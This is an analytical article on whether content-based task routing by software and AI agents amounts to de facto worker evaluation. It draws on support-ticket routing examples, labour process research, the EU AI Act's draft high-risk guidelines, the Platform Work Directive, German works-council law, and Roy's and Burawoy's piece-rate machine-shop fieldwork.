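# Content-based task routing by AI agents as de facto worker evaluation

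## What content-based routing is, and how it could judge workers

In content-based task routing, software decides who gets a task based on properties of the task itself, such as the text of a customer's message, the status of a hotel room or the location of a delivery order. This is part of algorithmic management. *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, defines algorithmic management as the use of programmed procedures to monitor, organise, direct and evaluate workers. People disagree about whether content-based routing, which looks like plain organising, also evaluates workers even where nobody set it up to do so.

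Support tickets, the records a company opens when customers ask for help, are a simple example of content-based routing. *Ticket Routing*, a 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic for businesses that want its language model Claude to sort their tickets, includes a sample in which a customer writes that an installer called Kevin put in fibre internet on Saturday and was "absolutely fantastic", and asks where to send a review. A short program passes only the ticket's text to the model. The prompt permits three categories: support, feedback and complaints; order tracking; and refunds and exchanges. The model returns a line of reasoning (the customer wants to leave positive feedback) and one category, which determines which team gets the ticket. A newer edition, *Ticket routing*, adds urgency and customer profile to the things a classifier may look for, but both are facts about the customer's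 side. The sample prompt that Anthropic now pairs with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model still has the ticket's contents as its only input.

To choose a person within a team, the software also needs some facts about the team's members. GitLab's *Round robin*, a page in the software company's public handbook, describes a script that does this for its support staff. The script lists the team, drops anyone on leave or outside working hours, adds up each remaining person's unsolved tickets, weighted by complexity, and gives the new ticket to whoever has the lowest total. Suppose a company joins the two systems. The message about Kevin would then go to an employee named Priya because it was about feedback and she had the lightest load that morning. The decision would take into account her shift and her open tickets, but not her ability, character or record.

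### Content, certificates, availability, behaviour, personality

The router is the rule, trained model or AI agent that assigns the task. Routing is content-based when the router uses properties of the task and no personal traits of the worker. Sending the message to the team is therefore content-based. Choosing Priya from the team is content-based only if her workload that morning does not count as a personal trait, which it usually should not.

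Routing by skill certificate uses a fact about the worker, namely whether she holds a qualification the job requires. A forklift permit is a clear example because an outside examiner issued it. The "skills" in support software can be less clear-cut. Zendesk's support software lets companies route by knowledge area or language ability, and if a supervisor decides who has a knowledge area, the supervisor has already evaluated workers before the router runs.

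Routing by availability assigns work to whoever is free, without judging the workers. The company still needs a rule for choosing among free agents. Zendesk gives the example of three online agents. Agent 1 has room for one more conversation and last received one five minutes ago, Agent 2 has room for two and last received one three minutes ago, and Agent 3 has room for three and last received one a minute ago. Agent 1 gets the next ticket if the company assigns by longest wait, while Agent 3 gets it if the company assigns by highest spare capacity, the alternative described in Zendesk's *Activating and configuring omnichannel routing*.

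However, an agent's spare capacity depends partly on how quickly they closed earlier chats. Microsoft's *The right work assignment method can improve agent satisfaction and utilization* describes two imaginary chat agents, Kayla and Finn, who have the same skills, can each handle three chats at once, and start with two. Kayla closes one of hers quickly, so the software gives her the next. They then have equal capacity again, and Microsoft's tie-break sends the following chat to Finn because Kayla received the last one. Microsoft recommends the method as a way to spread conversations evenly, and from minute to minute it does. Over a whole shift, though, it will give more chats to whoever closes them faster, even though the router has no record of speed.

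Routing by past behaviour directly uses response times, refusals or customer ratings. Routing by personality uses test scores or traits that a model has inferred. These are the two cases that nearly everyone agrees involve judging workers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) draw a similar line, with availability and required licences on one side and behavioural scores and personality tests on the other.

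Actual products mix these. Zendesk's triage feature detects a ticket's intent, language and sentiment, and a company can then assign tickets by those alone or also by agents' availability, capacity and skills. Whether routing is content-based therefore often depends on how a company has configured the product, and can differ between companies that use the same software.

### The argument for separation, and two ways it could fail

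The argument that content-based routing does not judge workers is that assignments depend only on the task. The assignment is *a* = *f*(*t*), where *t* is the task's properties and *f* is the router. Because no worker trait *w* appears in *f*, changing a worker's age, temperament or speed would not change the assignment of a given task. By this reasoning, the assignment carries no information about the worker, so it cannot be an evaluation of them.

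The argument does rule out some favoritism. A supervisor who saves the pleasant tickets for friends is using *w* to assign work, and a content-based router does not take *w* as an input. But the argument depends on the unstated assumption that *t* and *w* are unrelated, and it covers only the moment of assignment.

A router that uses only information about the task or its setting can still sort workers by a personal trait if it relies on correlated features, which are properties of the task or setting that tend to go with that trait. For example, if a router holds every ticket that arrives after 6 p.m. for the evening shift, and parents of young children mostly work days, then most of those parents won't get these tickets, even though the rule uses only the arrival time.

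Workload effects arise after the assignment and can occur even if *t* and *w* are unrelated. A company's staff records (tickets closed, minutes per ticket, customer ratings) depend on both the worker and the task, so *r* = *g*(*w*, *t*). A support worker who receives mostly disputed refunds will close fewer tickets an hour than a colleague who receives password resets, and a manager who looks at *r* without *t* will attribute the difference to the workers themselves. The result is a de facto worker evaluation, a judgment of workers that arises from routing or its records although nobody designed the system to judge them.

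"Judging" is too broad a term here, because routing can affect workers in three ways. It can shape a person's work by changing what she does all day and how much of it she does. It can rank people against each other. It can also discipline them, by attaching sanctions to what they do or by making them fear sanctions. Kayla's extra chats shape her day. They would rank her above Finn if a dashboard listed chats closed per agent, and they would discipline Finn if he had reason to think that whoever is at the bottom of the list loses their bonus.

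A heavier workload, then, is a harm, sometimes a serious one, but not in itself an evaluation. Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, point out that high workload combined with low autonomy is a well-known health risk. They expect algorithmic management to be associated, on balance, with worse mental well-being, though they also expect software to remove some of the obstacles that make work stressful. Their paper is theoretical and does not test these expectations. An agent who gets sixty tickets a day when forty would be reasonable suffers even if the company deletes every record each night. Evaluation begins when a person or program compares her with a colleague or a standard. If every bad workload counted as an evaluation, the separation claim would be trivially false of almost any router. The remedies also differ, because a cap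 on tickets reduces overload but does not correct a misleading league table.

### What labour process research adds

Researchers studied the link between assigning work and judging workers long before software assigned the work. Labour process research studies, mostly through fieldwork, how employers turn hired time into work and how workers respond. It starts from the premise that employers buy hours but need effort, and that the wage alone does not determine how much effort workers put into an hour. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) revived the field by describing how managers took planning away from workers and broke skilled jobs into simple pieces. In *The Anatomy of Work*, a review of four later books, Heron (1982) credits Braverman with the central insight but finds that the later writers saw far more conflict, with workers and managers both struggling for some control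 over the job.

One of those books, the economist Richard Edwards's *Contested Terrain* (1979), distinguishes three types of control. Under simple control, a boss supervises workers and gives them orders in person. Technical control builds the pace and method of work into equipment, as an assembly line does. Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job definitions and promotion ladders. In a support office, simple control would be the supervisor who walks over with a ticket, technical control would be the queue that puts the next ticket on the screen, and bureaucratic control would be the policy on who handles refunds and who becomes a senior agent.

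Heron doubts the historical sequence in which Edwards arranged his types. Textile mills had technical control well before 1900, and North American railways had bureaucratic control in the 1850s, long before the shift that Edwards places in the 1940s. This criticism weakens the chronology more than the types themselves. A content-based router is mostly technical control, with some bureaucratic control because someone had to write down the categories.

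The same book makes a second distinction that bears more directly on the separation claim. Whatever type of control an employer uses, it has to direct workers (specify what to do, in what order and how well), evaluate them, and discipline them through punishment and reward. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on workplace algorithms using this division and identifies two mechanisms for each of the three tasks.

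Employers direct workers by recommending and restricting. Recommending steers a worker towards the choice the employer prefers, while restricting limits what the worker can see or do. One hospital's software, for example, restricted the requests that pharmacy assistants could make of a stock robot, which helped patients waiting for prescriptions but intensified the assistants' work. Employers evaluate workers by recording and rating. A Canadian consulting firm used machine learning to calculate how long staff took on various tasks and to alert managers when a project seemed to be falling behind. Another company combined the opinions of managers, peers and clients into one score per contractor, and gave contractors with higher scores better access to projects. Employers discipline workers by replacing and rewarding. The freelance platform Upwork closed the accounts of people who kept bidding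 for projects and never won any, while other systems reward workers in real time, sometimes in the form of a game.

The separation claim is that an employer can direct by algorithm without evaluating or disciplining by algorithm. One of the review's examples suggests that this is plausible but may not last. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, analysed its messages and found that the word "ibuprofen" was sixteen times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Its software moved such messages to the front of the queue, and the average response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. This is prioritising by content, and Kellogg and colleagues report no judgment of any counsellor. But a service that can calculate that average presumably has the individual response times on file and could sort them by volunteer.

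The review does not show how often employers go on to do this. It catalogues what employers can do with algorithms, and many of its examples come from platforms such as Uber and Upwork, which rated their workers anyway. It also notes that employers using bureaucratic control have long rewarded workers with preferable tasks, so an assignment can itself be a form of discipline. For that to happen, data on the worker's conduct must reach the router, which is then no longer content-based, even if it was when installed. Eurofound describes this loop on labour platforms, where monitoring data are used to evaluate, reward or discipline workers and eventually influence what work they get next.

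### Four questions for any router

Whether a given system keeps tasks and workers apart depends on facts that four questions can bring out.

1. What does the router read? The answer lies in the list of inputs, including any past records from which someone trained it, and not in the product's description. For the ticket about Kevin, the inputs were the message, Priya's shift and her open tickets.

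2. Would the assignment change if two equally available and qualified workers swapped places? With GitLab's script it would not: give a colleague Priya's hours and Priya's load, and the colleague gets the ticket. A router that reads customer ratings fails at once. The test has a blind spot, which Kayla and Finn illustrate, because it treats availability as given and so passes a system in which quick work is what makes a person available.

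3. How does the work that people receive then differ? This covers the amount of work and also the task mix, the proportions of easy and hard tasks. Microsoft offers models that estimate a customer's mood and the effort that a request will take, for use in routing. Both are properties of the task, and a company that acts on them may well give some people harder queues than others. GitLab's complexity weights pull the other way, though two agents with equal totals can still hold very different tickets, a few hard ones against many easy ones.

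4. Who reads the resulting records, and with what consequence? The same log of minutes per ticket can feed a staffing forecast or a dismissal. The answer is seldom visible in the software, because it depends on what managers do with a report. Nor does the record always concern the person who got the ticket. The message that reached Priya was a customer's verdict on Kevin, and if her team forwards it to Kevin's manager, a router with no access to Kevin's file will have helped to add a page to it.

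## The European Union's line between task criteria and personal traits

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the separation claim. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts extra duties on high-risk systems, which include AI systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III. Point 4(b) of the annex concerns people who already have a job or a contract and covers, among other things, AI systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". It does not mention systems that allocate tasks based on the tasks themselves.

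A high-risk system is legal, but its provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must make sure that it is accurate, that people can oversee it, and that someone has assessed its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Employers also have to inform workers and their unions when introducing one. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, welcomed that duty while the Act was still a proposal, but regretted that it did not include consultation. If a router is not high-risk, the people who work under it get none of these protections from the Act.

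The duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the change on 29 June.

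The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for comment until 23 July, explain how the Commission reads the list. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) gave the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments up to 24 November, mentions a draft template for impact assessments but no final guidelines. The wording may therefore still change, and even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

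### From careers to inputs

The Commission begins by arguing, in paragraph 267, that allocating tasks is more than an operational matter because it can affect careers. Complex, visible or lucrative assignments can open the way to advancement, while repetitive or less valued ones can in practice rule out promotion and hold down income. For example, two junior lawyers might join a firm on the same day, and one works on company takeovers for three years while the other reviews leases. When the firm chooses a new partner, the takeover lawyer has the clients and the experience, even if nobody decided that she was the better lawyer.

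The Commission reads "personal traits or characteristics" broadly as a basis for allocating work. Personality tests and behavioural scores count, and paragraph 270 also includes punctuality, responsiveness to customers, reliability metrics and performance ratings. An AI system allocates work by personal traits if it withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline orders, or ranks outside lawyers by how quickly they respond. The legal text also says "individual behaviour", which would cover response times even if "trait" is an odd word for them.

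Paragraph 271 distinguishes a worker's personal traits or social identity from neutral, objective and external factors that prevent someone from doing the task, such as being unavailable or in the wrong place.

Paragraph 272 exempts an AI system from the allocation rule if it relies only on objective, neutral and external criteria tied directly to the requirements of the job. The Commission's examples are availability that workers have entered in a scheduling tool, a required accreditation such as a forklift permit, and distance from a delivery address, though it says only that distance should "generally" be acceptable. The criteria also must not be attributes that EU discrimination law covers or serve as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. The router that sent the message about Kevin to a feedback team easily qualifies because it reads nothing about any worker.

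Two of the Commission's examples fall on the personal-traits side of the line. A law firm's AI system combines associates' billing hours, turnaround times, responsiveness to emails and participation in voluntary firm activities into a score, and uses it to allocate client matters. A retail or logistics company's scheduler ranks workers for each shift using their punctuality, missed shifts, refusals and ratings. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts. Lower-ranked workers get less important shifts and possibly fewer of them, along with lower variable pay and less predictable weeks. Anyone who declines a "priority offer" loses priority for later ones.

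### Two other ways into point 4(b)

A router that allocates by content can still be high-risk if it also monitors or evaluates workers. The Commission treats monitoring as a separate ground in paragraph 274. The Act's wording is "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission reads the two as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough even if it never affects pay or hours. Performance includes the number of tasks completed and the speed of output, and behaviour includes declining tasks. If the ticket router also ranked agents each week by tickets closed, the ranking would make the system high-risk, even though assignments would still depend only on content and workload.

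Two examples that the Commission places outside point 4(b) depend on what happens to the records. In one, a courier company's AI system checks labels and compares each parcel's actual route with the expected one. If it finds a deviation, it informs only the employee in charge, who corrects it. A footnote adds that the company must not also intend the system for assessing performance. In the other, a food delivery platform tells couriers where it expects high demand, based on weather, past orders and traffic. Couriers can ignore the suggestion without penalty or reduced access to later work, and the platform keeps no register of who followed it. If the platform started keeping such a register and used it to decide who got orders, it would be allocating work by behaviour, even with the same demand forecast.

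These examples are stricter than the exemption in paragraph 272, which concerns only inputs. They also depend on who sees the records and what happens as a result.

Point 4(b) also covers AI systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, such as pay entitlements, working time and leave. Here the Commission does look at effects, so an operational choice can count as a "decision" if it materially affects rights or obligations under the contract. It still counts if a manager formally makes the decision but relies heavily on the system's output. Paragraph 262 sets a threshold of significance, which refusing leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours would meet, but assigning office space or choosing when somebody takes lunch within a shift would not.

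Sending Priya one ticket is presumably below the threshold too. The answer is less clear if the company pays a bonus per ticket closed and its router sends her disputed refunds for a year. Each assignment is trivial, but together they determine part of her pay. For platform accounts, the Commission accepts that frequent suspensions may have effects similar to termination, but it gives no such rule for the cumulative effect of task assignments.

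It is also unclear whether paragraph 272 would solve the company's problem. The Commission writes that systems using neutral criteria fall outside "the use case listed in point 4(b)", which could mean the whole point or only the part about allocating tasks. The narrower reading makes more sense because, under the broader one, a system that rates workers' output could escape classification by assigning their work according to forklift permits.

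### Permitted inputs with the same effects

The Commission thus justifies the allocation rule by the effects of task allocation on careers, but whether the rule applies depends on a system's inputs. Suppose the law firm deletes its score. Its new router reads only the field of law and the language of each matter, checks who has the required bar admission and is available, and sends takeovers to the corporate team and leases to the property team. The lawyer with the leases ends up where she was before, with three years of repetitive work and a poor chance of partnership. Yet the allocation rule does not cover the new router, because the router uses no information about her behaviour or character.

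The Act's phrase "based on" is hard to read as "resulting in", though one could argue that a court should look at the rule's purpose and include the new router. The EU regulates some kinds of allocation because of their effects on careers, but that does not make every allocation with such effects high-risk.

Some inputs are also hard to classify. The Commission accepts availability "as indicated by workers in scheduling tools", but much software calculates availability itself. In Microsoft's example, Kayla had a free slot partly because of her speed. If speed is behaviour, as paragraph 270 suggests, the draft supports calling this indirect allocation by behaviour. It also supports calling it allocation by availability, since an agent with three open chats and a limit of three cannot take another.

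Skill labels raise a similar problem when a supervisor assigns them. If "handles difficult customers" goes to whoever has the best ratings, regulators might well consider the ratings as well as the label, because the ratings still determine who gets the tasks. However, the Commission's examples of acceptable accreditation are all formal.

The condition about proxies also leaves gaps. It lists nationality and ethnicity, and its reference to discrimination law may extend it to sex, age and disability. EU law can treat a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage without good reason, and Italian courts have applied this principle to the ranking of delivery riders. A rule that holds evening tickets for the evening shift might therefore count as indirect discrimination if it mostly excluded mothers. But no discrimination law protects workers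 for being slow or impatient. If a feature is a proxy for speed or temperament, the condition does not apply, and a router can sort people by that feature while meeting every requirement in paragraph 272.

### What the provider intends

Point 4(b) applies to systems "intended to be used" for the purposes it lists, and the intention that counts is the provider's. The European Commission judges that intention from the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. A provider whose advertising promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid point 4(b) by forbidding them in its terms of service. If a company sells ticket software with the promise that managers will "spot their weakest agents", that promise is part of the software's intended purpose. The Commission is stricter with providers of general-purpose systems. If they present a system as suitable for almost anything and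 do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

This is a serious limit, because nobody intends a de facto evaluation. A provider can intend its router to sort tickets, but a manager can still use the resulting log to decide whom to dismiss.

Article 25 of the Act deals with part of this. An employer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. That would probably apply to a company that connected its ticket router to an AI tool for writing appraisals. It is much less likely to apply to a manager who opens the log in a spreadsheet and sorts it by closing time, because no AI system does the evaluating.

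The Act also applies only to AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the Commission stresses that not all automated decision-making qualifies. GitLab's ticket-counting script is probably too simple to be an AI system, no matter how anyone uses its records.

### Exemptions, and why profiling removes them

Even a system that falls under point 4(b) can avoid the high-risk label through Article 6(3). A provider may exempt its system if it does one of the following:

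- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

All four exemptions rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision. Providers assess this themselves, but the Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by grade level is a narrow procedural task, while scoring each one or labelling it "useful" or "less useful" is not. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. McCann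 FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement of finished work.

A purely content-based router does not need the Article 6(3) exemptions, because the allocation rule does not cover it. The exemptions matter more for the records. In one of the Commission's examples, a manufacturer's AI system collects attendance data that employees have entered in a timekeeping application, arranges the data in dashboards and sends them to managers each month. The Commission exempts the system as preparatory because it calculates no scores, flags nobody and leaves the evaluation to the managers. A de facto evaluation can start from a similar dashboard, such as one that shows how many tickets each agent closed but not how difficult they were. That dashboard probably would not qualify for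 the exemption, though, because the software would be measuring output and not just collecting what employees had entered.

A system that performs profiling cannot be exempted. The AI Act takes the term from EU data protection law, which defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Classifying people by characteristics such as age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from the classification.

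Two of the Commission's examples show the difference. An AI system that checks public officials' past eligibility decisions for unusual patterns as quality control, without evaluating the officials, can be exempt. A system that looks for departures from a company's usual recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics cannot be exempt, even if detecting patterns would otherwise have qualified. The exemptions are for systems with little influence on what happens to people, so it would be strange to extend them to a system that evaluates a person.

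The definition of profiling therefore covers an evaluation of workers that a provider presents as mere paperwork, but not one that arises by accident, because the definition requires that evaluation be the objective.

### Combined systems and AI agents

In paragraph 75, the Commission addresses providers that might try to stay outside the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If several AI systems jointly influence an individual decision in a materially important way, the Commission assesses them as one system, and exemptions for single parts no longer apply. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided that together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

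A support office might use three agents. One labels tickets by subject, another tracks each employee's average closing time, and a third uses the labels and averages to choose who gets each ticket. The labelling agent has no information about workers and would be content-based on its own. But together the three allocate work by past speed, and the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system.

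If the third agent stops reading the averages and the remaining parts are genuinely separable, labelling and assigning again fall outside the allocation rule. The agent that keeps the averages needs its own assessment, and it may well count as monitoring because it records each employee's output speed.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent that decides for itself what to look up. If a company gives an agent access to the staff database and tells it to get tickets resolved quickly, the agent may consult response times without being told to. A list of inputs drawn up in advance would not show this. The Commission's approach to general-purpose systems helps somewhat, because a provider that never excluded such use may have "intended" it. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents on 16 November as a possible subject for its advice.

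### For and against a test of inputs

The best argument for testing inputs is that a provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market. At that point it knows what the router reads, but not how a customer will pay its staff, how many hard tickets will arrive or whom a manager will promote. A test of effects would require the provider to predict all this for every customer, and identical software could be classified differently at two companies.

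An input test is also easier to apply and to check. The Commission says that a limited list of uses spares most AI systems in the listed areas an unnecessary burden, and an authority can compare a list of inputs with the law without studying years of promotions. Almost any scheduling or routing software affects somebody's workload, so a test of effects without a high threshold would cover nearly all of it. An input test also gives employers that want to avoid the extra duties a reason to stop feeding ratings and refusals into their software, which benefits workers.

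Businesses find even the present draft too broad. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups used the consultation to complain of legal uncertainty and to warn that too many systems, including general-purpose AI, could become high-risk. Before the Act became law, the union federation industriAll Europe had complained of ambiguities and loopholes in the threshold for high-risk systems, and objected that workers would be told only about the systems above it. An input test strengthens that objection, because an employer does not have to announce a content-based router as high-risk even if it changes everyone's work.

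The argument against the test is that it does not measure what the Commission says it is worried about. Even if a router's inputs include no data on workers' behaviour, workers may get tasks that are not comparable and still have their results compared as though they were. Employers might also replace a visible score with a less visible one, for example by turning ratings into skill labels.

The timing argument is good, but it justifies an input test only at the point of sale. Somebody could still examine the effects later, once people have worked under the system. The input test seems right for deciding what a provider must do before launch, but it does not seem to justify telling workers that their software does not judge them.

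### Platform work and the effects on access to work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as food delivery couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to systems that take or support decisions that significantly affect these workers, including decisions on their access to assignments, their earnings and their working time. The test is the effect on workers, regardless of whether the system used a rating or only the distance to a restaurant. A router that sends orders to the nearest courier will generally fall outside the AI Act's allocation rule, but the directive covers it if its decisions significantly affect who gets work.

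Platforms must then tell workers the system's main parameters and the weight given to each. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the automated decisions have affected people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Because this evaluation measures effects after launch, it doesn't depend on predicting them. These duties don't guarantee fair work, since a platform can fully explain a bad system.

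Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether all of them met the deadline. A directive binds states and does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a courier in a country that has not yet written it into law may have few of these rights against a platform.

The directive also leaves out most of the workplaces where software routes tasks, because a hotel, a warehouse or a company's own support office is not normally a digital labour platform. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that the directive, the AI Act and data protection law each protect workers, but that none covers every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. A system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair schedules.

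One solution would be to extend the directive's approach to all workers, as *Pro-worker AI* recommended. This was an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes employers, workers and other groups. The members from the Employers' Group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. The European Parliament also called for EU action on algorithmic management, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* described the Commission's reply of 10 March 2026 as vague.

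The Commission has since been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) included algorithmic management in its reply to the first consultation in January. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, writing on 30 November, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt a proposal in early December. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from others. They also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of such systems, because hearing about a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence.

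### The German test of suitability

German law gives employees some of that influence. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, a works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, has a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court has held since the 1970s that a device meets this definition if it is objectively suited to monitoring, whether or not the employer wants to monitor anyone.

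This is almost the reverse of the AI Act's approach. Under the Act, a ticket router intended only for sorting may stay outside point 4(b) even if it logs who closed which ticket and when. That log meets the German test because a manager could use it to compare employees. The employer then needs an agreement with the works council, or a decision from a conciliation board if they cannot agree. They might agree to delete names after a month or to ban the use of closing times in appraisals.

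The court has also applied the test to records that come from customers. A German blood donation service had a Facebook page where visitors could post comments about the staff. In 2016 the court held that the works council had a right of co-determination over that function, because the comments could concern the behaviour or performance of identifiable employees. The message praising Kevin is a similar record, and a system that stores it and forwards it to his manager could raise the same issue.

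The German test has drawbacks. Nearly all modern software records who did what, so employers may have to negotiate over tools that nobody would use to judge workers. The test also doesn't help employees who have no works council. Nor does it account for differences in task difficulty, so a works council that bargains over the use of closing times still has to notice that one worker got the disputed refunds and another the password resets.

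Some evidence suggests that involving workers need not make the software less useful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to establish this, particularly in a country where employers are used to works councils.

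## Easy and hard jobs in a piece-rate machine shop

In 1944 Donald Roy, a doctoral student in sociology at the University of Chicago, took a job as a drill operator in a metalworking plant near the city. About a month later he began recording what happened in the shop, including his own output, and he continued for ten months. Thirty years later Michael Burawoy, another Chicago doctoral student, became a machine operator in what turned out to be the same factory, as the American Sociological Association's *Michael Burawoy* recounts. Their studies are the classic fieldwork on how much a worker's results depend on which jobs he happens to get.

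Roy worked at the plant in wartime. According to Jean-Michel Chapoulie's introduction to *Un sociologue à l'usine* (2006), a French edition of Roy's articles, the plant grew from about 750 employees in 1939 to 4,000 in 1944. Roy's own shop had just over a hundred workers, and he worked the evening shift, from three to eleven, when fewer supervisors were around. By 1974 the plant, which Burawoy calls Allied, had about a thousand employees and was the engine division of a multinational that made farm and construction machinery. Burawoy got his job there with help from a close relative who managed the engineering department, according to Burawoy and Lukacs's *Mythologies of Work* (1985). In a Social Science Space interview, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he described himself there as "unskilled but officially semi-skilled".

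### Loose and tight rates

The operators worked on piece rates, so their pay depended on how many pieces they finished. For each job the company set a number of pieces per hour that counted as 100 percent. If a competent operator could easily beat that number, the rate was loose and the job was "gravy". If he could hardly reach it, the rate was tight and the job was a "stinker".

Allied paid operators more for output above 100 percent, but never less than the wage for 100 percent. Hourly pay was roughly *B* × max(1, *q*/*s*), where *B* is the guaranteed hourly wage, *s* is the number of pieces required per hour and *q* is the number the operator handed in per hour.

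Suppose *B* is one dollar, close to the $1.01 an hour that men averaged in American machinery plants during Roy's fieldwork, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Structure in the Machinery Industries, January 1945* (1946). An operator gets two jobs, each with a rate of ten pieces an hour. On Monday the metal is soft and he drills fifteen an hour. On Tuesday it is hard and he drills seven. By the formula he earns $1.50 an hour on Monday and $1.00 on Tuesday, and his output falls from 150 percent of the rate to 70 percent, although he worked just as hard on both days.

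The guarantee limits how much pay he loses on a bad job. Banki, the Hungarian factory that Burawoy and Lukacs compare with Allied, had no guarantee, so there he would have earned 70 cents an hour on Tuesday. How much a worker loses from a bad assignment therefore depends partly on the pay rules, which can differ between shops that assign jobs in the same way.

Rates were often wrong because jobs were hard to time. In the 1940s, time-study men with stopwatches timed jobs on the shop floor when they suspected the rates were loose. Operators could easily deceive them, presumably by working more slowly while being timed, and the foremen disliked the disruption as much as the operators did. By the 1970s, industrial engineers in a distant office looked through output records instead, but they rarely changed a rate and had little idea which ones were loose.

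### Holding back output

Roy found in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) that operators restricted their output daily, and in more than one way. On easy "gravy jobs", they practiced quota restriction, stopping at a figure they considered safe because producing more could prompt the company to cut the rate. They goldbricked, or took it easy, on "stinkers", where even hard work would not beat the guaranteed wage and extra effort therefore earned them nothing.

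Burawoy found much the same at Allied, where the safe figure was 140 percent. Operators often produced more than that but held the surplus for a worse day. The operator with the soft metal could drill 120 pieces in eight hours, hand in 112 and save eight.

Both habits make the records a poor guide to ability. On a gravy job, an operator who could reach 180 percent and one who could barely reach 140 both hand in 140. On a stinker, a record of 60 percent may belong to an operator who could have managed 90 but saw no point in it. The records hide differences between operators and exaggerate differences between jobs, so a manager who ranked operators by their weekly percentages would be ranking them largely by which jobs they got.

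Some well-known experts of the time nevertheless looked for the explanation in the workers. Elton Mayo directed the later phases of a study at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, near Chicago, which also tried to relate workers' complaints to their personalities. According to Chapoulie, Mayo thought that workers limited output because they followed an inferior social code and failed to understand management. Roy objected that Mayo simply assumed management acted sensibly. The objection seems right, because an operator who stops at 140 percent to protect his rate understands that management may cut it if he produces more.

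### How an operator got his next job

Assignment depended partly on content, since each part needed a certain kind of machine and its delivery date determined how urgent it was. But *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy's book on the plant, describes operators getting their jobs from a scheduling man, with whom they could bargain. An operator on good terms with him had a better chance of a gravy job, or at least of not getting three stinkers in a row. This arrangement was closer to what Edwards calls simple control than to a queue on a screen.

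Foremen mattered most when an order was late. Allied's operators often had to interrupt a run to start a "hot job", which Burawoy and Lukacs describe as an order the company needed "yesterday". The operator had to take down his set-up, the arrangement of tools and fixtures for the part he was making, build another, and later set up the first job again. At Banki, Burawoy saw this happen only once in two months, and the operator was furious.

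Seniority had a slower effect. It helped operators when they bid for a vacancy on another machine, and the machine determined which jobs they could get at all. The chance to move also gave experienced operators some bargaining power, since a foreman who wanted to keep them had a reason to treat them well.

The shop therefore fails the test of swapping two equally able workers. If a newcomer replaced a popular veteran, the scheduling man might give him different jobs. So the shop is not an example of content-based routing, but it still shows what such routing could do, because the jobs would have been unequal no matter who assigned them.

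For example, suppose a scheduling man assigns jobs purely by delivery date, half of all jobs are gravy, and each operator gets four jobs a week. If the mix is random, one operator in sixteen will get only gravy that week and another one in sixteen only stinkers. In a shop of a hundred operators, about six will have records near 140 percent and about six will have records of perhaps 70 percent, even if all hundred are equally good.

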